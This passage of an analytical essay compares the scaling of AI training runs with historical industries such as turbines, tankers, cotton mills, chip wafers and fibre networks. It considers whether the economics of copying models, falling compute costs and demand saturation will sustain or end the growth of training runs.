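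The two physical causes that limited tankers and turbines are weaker for AI. A lab may be able to spread a training run over several sites, whereas a tanker has to pass through a canal in one piece. A broken blade can shut down a whole turbine, but if a chip fails, a lab can replace it and restart from a saved copy of the model. A method that works in small experiments but fails at full size would be a more serious problem, and this may have contributed to OpenAI's pre-training difficulties before GPT-5.

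Small power plants are also a weak precedent, because turbines and training runs are made large for different reasons. A large turbine makes the same electricity more cheaply, and several small ones can replace it because their output adds up. A large training run makes a better model, and two models trained with half the compute each can't simply be combined to match it, although ensembles and specialist models recover some of the lost quality. Small models would replace large ones mainly where customers had stopped caring about the extra quality.

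A growing market is a stronger reason to train a larger AI model than to build a larger turbine, because a trained model can be copied. When electricity use doubles, power companies need more turbines, but not necessarily bigger ones. A lab can serve twice as many customers with copies of the same model, so it can spread the cost of a larger training run over all of them. If a better model is worth $10 a year more to each customer, 100 million customers would justify spending up to $1 billion a year on the improvement, and a billion customers would justify up to $10 billion.

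But copying could also make a slump in training much deeper. Power companies have to keep buying turbines even when demand is flat, because turbines wear out. A trained model doesn't, so if customers were satisfied with it, a lab could go on selling copies for years without training a larger model, or any new model at all.

The hardest part of the comparison to judge is whether customers will eventually have as much AI as they want. People can wear only so many clothes, but the potential market for AI that could do most human work would include all wages. Bessen also points out that AI might create new products for needs that nobody can meet today. In the demand model, cheaper computing lets people afford more uses from a fixed list, but a more capable AI model makes the list longer. Demand could then stay elastic for much longer than it did for cloth.

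AI prices are also falling much faster than cloth prices ever did. Output per hour in American cotton mills rose about thirtyfold over the whole nineteenth century. At present rates, FLOP per dollar will rise that much in eight and a half years, and cheaper chips and better methods together will make a fixed pre-training result thirty times cheaper in just over two years. Bessen thought that markets for AI might saturate after a couple of decades, but at these rates demand for the uses that current models can serve could saturate well before then. Further growth would then depend on larger runs making new uses possible.

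The comparison with wafers is stronger, because copying a finished model doesn't give a lab more researchers or more chips for experiments. If developing better methods improves models more than putting the same effort into a larger run, a lab has the same reason as TSMC to keep the size constant. It would probably do so only until it had developed those methods, because a good method usually makes a larger run more valuable too.

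The financial precedents apply to AI almost unchanged. A data-centre company may be unable to pay its interest this year even if its market will be vast in ten years. The fibre companies correctly predicted that the internet would become enormous, and many went bankrupt anyway. The 1978 electricity law is also relevant, because it helped to end the era of giant plants without limiting their size. A rule about how much compute labs may use for research could similarly help to end the growth of training runs without limiting their size directly.
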